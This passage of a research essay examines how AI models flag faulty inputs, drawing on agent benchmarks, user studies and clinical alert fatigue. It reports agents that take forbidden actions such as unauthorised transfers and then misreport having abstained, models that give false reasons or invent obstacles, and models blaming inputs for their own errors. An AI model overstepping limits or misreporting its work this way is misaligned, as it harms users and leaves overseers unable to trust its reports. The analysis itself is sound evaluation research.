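The drawback was that the model also flagged correct images. Ahmed and colleagues trained one model four times, changing only the random starting point, and the share of correct images it declined to answer about ranged from 3.5% to 25%. If 50 of every 1,000 images were wrong, the best version would raise about 33 false flags and the worst about 238. A developer would have to measure the false-flag rate of each trained copy before using it.

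### Agents that act and then object

Researchers can check what an agent did as well as what it wrote. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments, such as email and banking systems. In each pair, the agent should do one task but refuse or ask about the other, which differs by a single change. That change might remove a detail from the request, make two sources contradict each other, or break a necessary tool.

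An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both halves correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0. One that refuses at random with probability p scores p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The best two of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini completed more of the sound tasks (90.5% against 76.5%), while Opus abstained on more of the faulty ones (79.0% against 65.4%). Averaged over all the models, pairs with missing tools were the easiest, at 67%, and pairs with conflicting evidence were the hardest, at 28%.

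For tasks that require an action, the program checks the log for forbidden steps, and a judge model separately decides whether the final reply abstains. The agents' runs on faulty tasks fell into four groups:

- In 59.9%, they abstained and told the user.
- In 17.8%, they took no forbidden action but didn't report a problem.
- In 19.7%, they went ahead without objecting.
- In 2.6%, or 115 runs, they acted and then gave a reply that the judge read as abstaining.

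Liu and colleagues call the last group post-hoc abstention and consider it the most dangerous, because the user may believe that nothing has happened. About one in ten of GPT-5.1's runs on faulty tasks that called for an action ended this way. These runs may include both true and false reports, though. An agent might cancel a flight too soon, find that it can't book another and report both facts, or it might cancel the flight and claim to have held back. The judge doesn't see the log and gives only a yes or no on abstention, so the figure doesn't separate the two cases.

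In the logs of tasks where the fault appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool result had revealed it. In another 23%, the agent never reached the evidence, and in 3% it acted too early to have seen it. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail to comply with what they know. That goes further than the evidence, because text can appear in a model's input without the model recognising what it means. But some failures clearly fit their conclusion, such as the unauthorised $500 transfers that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each made after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing.

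Instructions helped more here than they did with false premises. The researchers added a strict instruction to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools before acting. Gemini 3 Flash's score on pairs rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, while its abstentions on sound tasks rose from 5.4% to 11.5%. To find out whether it had become more discerning or only more cautious, they calculated

d′ = z(share of faulty tasks abstained on) − z(share of sound tasks abstained on)

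where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that abstains at random has a d′ of 0. Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 1.49 to 1.90, so it did get better at telling the tasks apart. But the researchers wrote the instruction knowing which faults the test contained, and a hospital wouldn't have that advantage.

AgentAbstain doesn't separately score whether a reply states the true cause. The judge receives guidance on what a good abstention looks like for each kind of fault, but returns a single verdict. Since the researchers know what they changed in each pair, they could easily add a second verdict on whether the reply named that change.

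### Telling an error from a misreport

Some models in the tool tests withheld a value and gave a false reason, and in November 2026 OpenAI reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra invent obstacles during safety research. A false reason alone doesn't show whether the model was mistaken, so researchers also need a record of what the model did or had worked out.

| Comparison | What it can establish | Main weakness |
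|---|---|---|
| Reply with the input | The named fault doesn't exist | The model may have overlooked something |
| Reply with the log of actions | The model did something that it denies | Covers actions only |
| Reply with the written reasoning | The model wrote one cause and reported another | Reasoning can leave things out |
| Reply with a second copy's answer to a plain question about the input | The model is able to find the item | The first copy may still have missed it |

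The log is the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's account. If an agent reports that the laboratory system returned nothing, but the log contains a creatinine of 2.0 from that system, the report is false. The agent's reasoning may then show whether it read the value. A probe could help when the reasoning doesn't show what the model noticed, as with false premises, but only researchers with access to the activations could use one.

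None of the tests in this section checks the second condition for an honest flag. They measure whether a model abstained, acknowledged a problem or described something it never received, but they don't supply the item a flag names and check whether the answer becomes right. They also don't report whether false flags fall mainly on requests the model would have got wrong, so they can't distinguish the two models with 64% precision.

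AgentAbstain could be extended to do both. Agents already flag some of its sound tasks by mistake. Researchers could rerun all the sound tasks with an instruction to proceed and measure how often the agent fails. If it fails on half of the sound tasks it had flagged but only a tenth of the others, they should repeat the item it had reported as missing or faulty in each flagged task. If that doesn't fix the failures, the agent has been reporting its own errors as faults in the input.

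## Whether flags help the people who receive them

An accurate flag, such as one for a missing phone number, can still be useless to a doctor. Even a relevant flag takes time to read and may lead to a blood test, so it helps only if it improves enough decisions to justify the extra time and testing.

### When a flag is worth raising

Decision theorists call the gain from learning something before acting the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to models that can either act or ask the user a question first:

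value of asking = expected result after the answer − expected result of the best action now

The model should ask if this value is greater than the cost of the question.

The same rule works for flags. Take the creatinine of 1.0 from 14 months ago, which supports the full dose. Suppose that an overdose costs 100 and a new blood test costs 5. Let p be the chance that the old value misleads, meaning that the man's creatinine has since risen above about 1.67 and the full dose is now too high. Giving the full dose without a test has an expected loss of 100p. Testing first costs 5 and, if the new result is accurate, prevents the overdose. The model should therefore flag the old value when

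100p > 5, or p > 5%

In general, the threshold is the cost of checking divided by the loss that checking would prevent. The arithmetic is the same as in Chow's rule, except that p is the chance that a particular fault changes the decision rather than the chance that the answer is wrong for any reason.

The doctor could also reduce the dose without a test. If undertreating the clot counts as a loss of 50, the expected loss from doing so is 50 × (1 − p), which falls below 5 once p is above 90%. A new test is therefore worthwhile only when p is between 5% and 90%. Above 90%, the doctor should reduce the dose straight away.

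The threshold is much higher for a trivial question. Suppose someone asks out of curiosity how many people live in Oslo, and the only source is two years old. If having to find a newer figure is half as bad as getting a wrong one, the threshold is 50%. If it is twice as bad, no flag is worth raising, and the model should answer and mention the year.

Dong and colleagues built such differences into their tests by making a correct medical diagnosis worth 10 points and a correct guess in an animal game worth 1. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. But the researchers chose the penalty, and a hospital would have to measure the actual burden of each question. That burden also depends on timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that when people are interrupted affects how well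 they do the task.

### Four forms of reply

Once a flag is worth raising, the model still has to word it. These replies all respond to the 14-month-old creatinine.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't recommend a dose." |
| General caveat | "Give the full dose, but I can make mistakes, so please check." |
| Named fault | "The creatinine result is 14 months old." |
| Provisional answer with the fault and the remedy | "The first 60 mg is the same either way. Test creatinine now, because the last result is 14 months old. Repeat the dose after 12 hours if the result is below about 1.67, or after 24 hours if it is higher." |

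The last reply looks the most useful, but user studies give reasons for caution about all four.

### General caveats make people more careful about everything

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

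When the AI used these phrases, people agreed with it on 74.8% of questions, down from 80.9%, and their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who had no AI answers got 74.2% right, so the hedging mostly offset the accuracy lost by consulting an inaccurate AI.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. People who saw hedges were about as accurate on the unhedged answers (73.6%) as on the hedged ones (75.7%). This suggests that the hedges made them more careful in general, which helps when half the answers are wrong but might waste time with a better model.

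Uncertainty scores produced by the model itself did not help in a later study. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar questions and showed some of them a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Accuracy was 66% without scores and 62% to 65% with them, a difference that was not significant. People who saw scores for each step opened the linked sources on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web less. They seem to have partly relied on the more detailed scores instead of checking.

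A standing disclaimer did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested three ways to discourage misplaced trust. On logic questions from a law school entrance exam, the disclaimer was the most effective of the three at helping people rely on the model when they should, and it added little time. Highlighting uncertain words or removing the direct answer only made people rely on the model less. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review that covers this trial, concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour.

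### Naming the cause is popular but may not change decisions

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested whether explaining the source of a model's uncertainty helps people. They had 208 people decide whether to use a model's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone saw a certainty score and could open the two evidence documents. One group also read which passages agreed or conflicted and how this affected the model's certainty. Another read an ordinary justification of the verdict.

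| | Reasons for the uncertainty | Reasons for the verdict | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Rated helpfulness of the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The differences in the first row were not significant. People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the bare score, but they opened less of the evidence when given an explanation. The explanations of uncertainty came from a method called CLUE. In its original evaluation, *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), people also rated CLUE's explanations as more helpful than ones not tied to particular passages. Such ratings are evidently a poor guide to whether an explanation improves decisions.

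This is a hard test of whether naming the cause helps, because some participants found the explanations contradictory and the explanations didn't suggest what to do next. A flag such as "The creatinine result is 14 months old" is much easier to understand and act on.

Reasons also make refusals more acceptable when refusals are infrequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of right answers, wrong answers and, for most participants, refusals. Some refusals gave a reason, either that relevant information was lacking or that the information conflicted. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant.

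People were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. They also didn't consider a system's answers more accurate because it sometimes refused. A developer who trains a model on user ratings could therefore teach it to stop raising flags, including correct ones. However, the reasons given for refusing in this study were vague, and people might respond better to a refusal that names the missing document.

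### Silence and guesses can both mislead

Doctors may misread an unexplained refusal. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. For each possible cause, an AI system either gave a prediction or displayed "the model defers to you". The table covers the predictions the system was set to withhold, about 89% of which were wrong.

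| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Naming the fault, which the study didn't test, might prevent this misreading, since "the chest X-ray is missing" doesn't suggest that the patient's lungs are clear.

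Showing people an AI's uncertain answer can make them less accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), 198 people looked for animals in difficult wildlife photographs. Their accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% when they were told that the AI had deferred to them. Across all conditions, showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The researchers had chosen photographs on which the guess was right only half the time, so it could mislead people as often as it helped.

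A provisional dose is more useful than such a guess if it comes with the condition it depends on. But a hurried doctor may copy the dose and skip the condition, and these experiments don't show how often that would happen.

People may also become less critical of a model's work after answering its questions. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people review plans for everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the sound plans, 76% against 61%, so they were more accepting overall but no better at telling sound plans from faulty ones.

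They were more likely to miss a mistake in a part of the plan that a question had covered. Similarly, a doctor who supplies a new creatinine result might assume that the model has now accounted for the patient's kidney function, and not notice that the model used the wrong dosing threshold.

### Choosing between the four

The provisional answer is best when waiting is harmful and the model can state what the answer depends on. In the enoxaparin case, both schedules begin with the same 60 mg, so the doctor can treat the clot now and has 12 hours to get the test result.

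Naming the fault without giving an answer is safer when the model can't narrow down the possibilities, or when someone might copy a number without reading the conditions attached to it. A general caveat suits faults that leave no trace, such as a clerk's plausible typing error, because the model has nothing specific to name. A standing notice can cover these faults without adding a sentence to every reply. A bare refusal is rarely the best response to an input fault, and makes sense mainly when giving the reason would reveal something private, such as details from another patient's misfiled report.

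### How often doctors ignore alerts

Hospitals have used automatic warnings about drug doses, allergies and interactions for decades. According to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, doctors override 49% to 96% of these warnings. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for drug-allergy alerts at two large academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

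Many overrides are justified, because the patient has taken the drug safely before or the warning is irrelevant. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can lead doctors to dismiss true ones automatically, which researchers call alert fatigue. One type of alert can also make doctors less responsive to other types.

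The two main explanations suggest different remedies. If doctors have too much to read in too little time, shorter flags would help. If they stop responding because they have seen the same alert many times, the system should avoid repeating flags they have already considered.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept it. These figures come from older alert systems, and flags from a language model might be more specific. But doctors will see these flags on the same screens, after years of learning to dismiss warnings.

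### Measuring usefulness

A hospital could judge its flags by four measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share acted on | Flags that lead staff to check or change something / all flags | Staff may also act on false flags |
| Errors averted per flag | (Wrong doses without flags − wrong doses with flags) / all flags | Needs a comparison group |
| Time lost | Minutes spent on false flags, including those that staff dismiss | Leaves out the effect on later alerts |
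| Right item named | Flags where supplying the named item settles the decision / flags acted on | Misses flags that lead a doctor to find a different fault |

Errors averted per flag is the most important measure because it captures the benefit to patients. The share of flags acted on is much easier to collect but can be misleading. If a model reports its own errors as faulty inputs, staff may order every test it suggests, and the share acted on would be 100% even though many of the blood tests were unnecessary. The last measure would reveal this, because the new results would not settle the dose.

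### More flags or fewer

The argument for more flags is that a flag is worth raising even at the 5% threshold, where 19 of every 20 are false, because one overdose is as bad as 20 blood tests. Doctors are also unlikely to look for a fault that the model hasn't flagged.

The case for fewer flags is that each one affects how doctors respond to the next. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 records contain a fault that would lead to an overdose. A broad system flags 45 of these and 200 sound records, while a narrow one flags 30 faulty records and 20 sound ones. The table uses the same costs as before and assumes that doctors act on a random selection of the flags.

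| | Broad system | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 245 | 50 |
| Net saving if doctors act on every flag | 3,275 | 2,750 |
| Share acted on, allowing for fatigue | 10% | 80% |
| Overdoses averted | 4.5 | 24 |
| Net saving | about 330 | 2,200 |

The broad system raises 195 more flags than the narrow one, and 15 of these (7.7%) are correct. Each therefore passes the 5% test on its own, but together they cause enough fatigue to make the system worse. The broad system would be better only if doctors still acted on more than about 67% of its flags.

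The 10% and 80% are invented, although doctors override older alerts about as often as the 10% implies. Until someone measures how doctors respond to a language model's flags, the override rates are a reason to interrupt doctors only for faults likely to change the treatment. The model can mention other faults in the reply itself, for example by putting the date beside the creatinine value.

A field experiment could settle how many flags to raise, and could be run in a network of clinics such as Penda Health in Nairobi, which already uses a language model to support its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda tried to get the model to intervene at key moments without causing alert fatigue.

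Researchers would randomly assign whole clinics to five groups, because fatigue builds up in doctors rather than patients. In one group, the system would record its flags without showing them, and a pharmacist would step in if a patient was in danger. Each of the other four would combine a low or high flagging threshold with a reply that either names only the fault or gives a provisional answer along with the fault and the remedy.

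The experiment should last at least six months, so that fatigue has time to develop. In every group, a random sample of patients would have new blood tests whether or not the model had raised a flag, so that researchers could tell how many faults it had missed. Independent reviewers would count the wrong doses, including any the pharmacist had prevented. Researchers would also track how often doctors overrode the clinics' other alerts.

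The most important comparison is between the low and high thresholds in the final month. The clinics should raise more flags if the low threshold still prevents enough additional wrong doses to justify the extra tests and time, but fewer if its advantage has disappeared because doctors have stopped responding.
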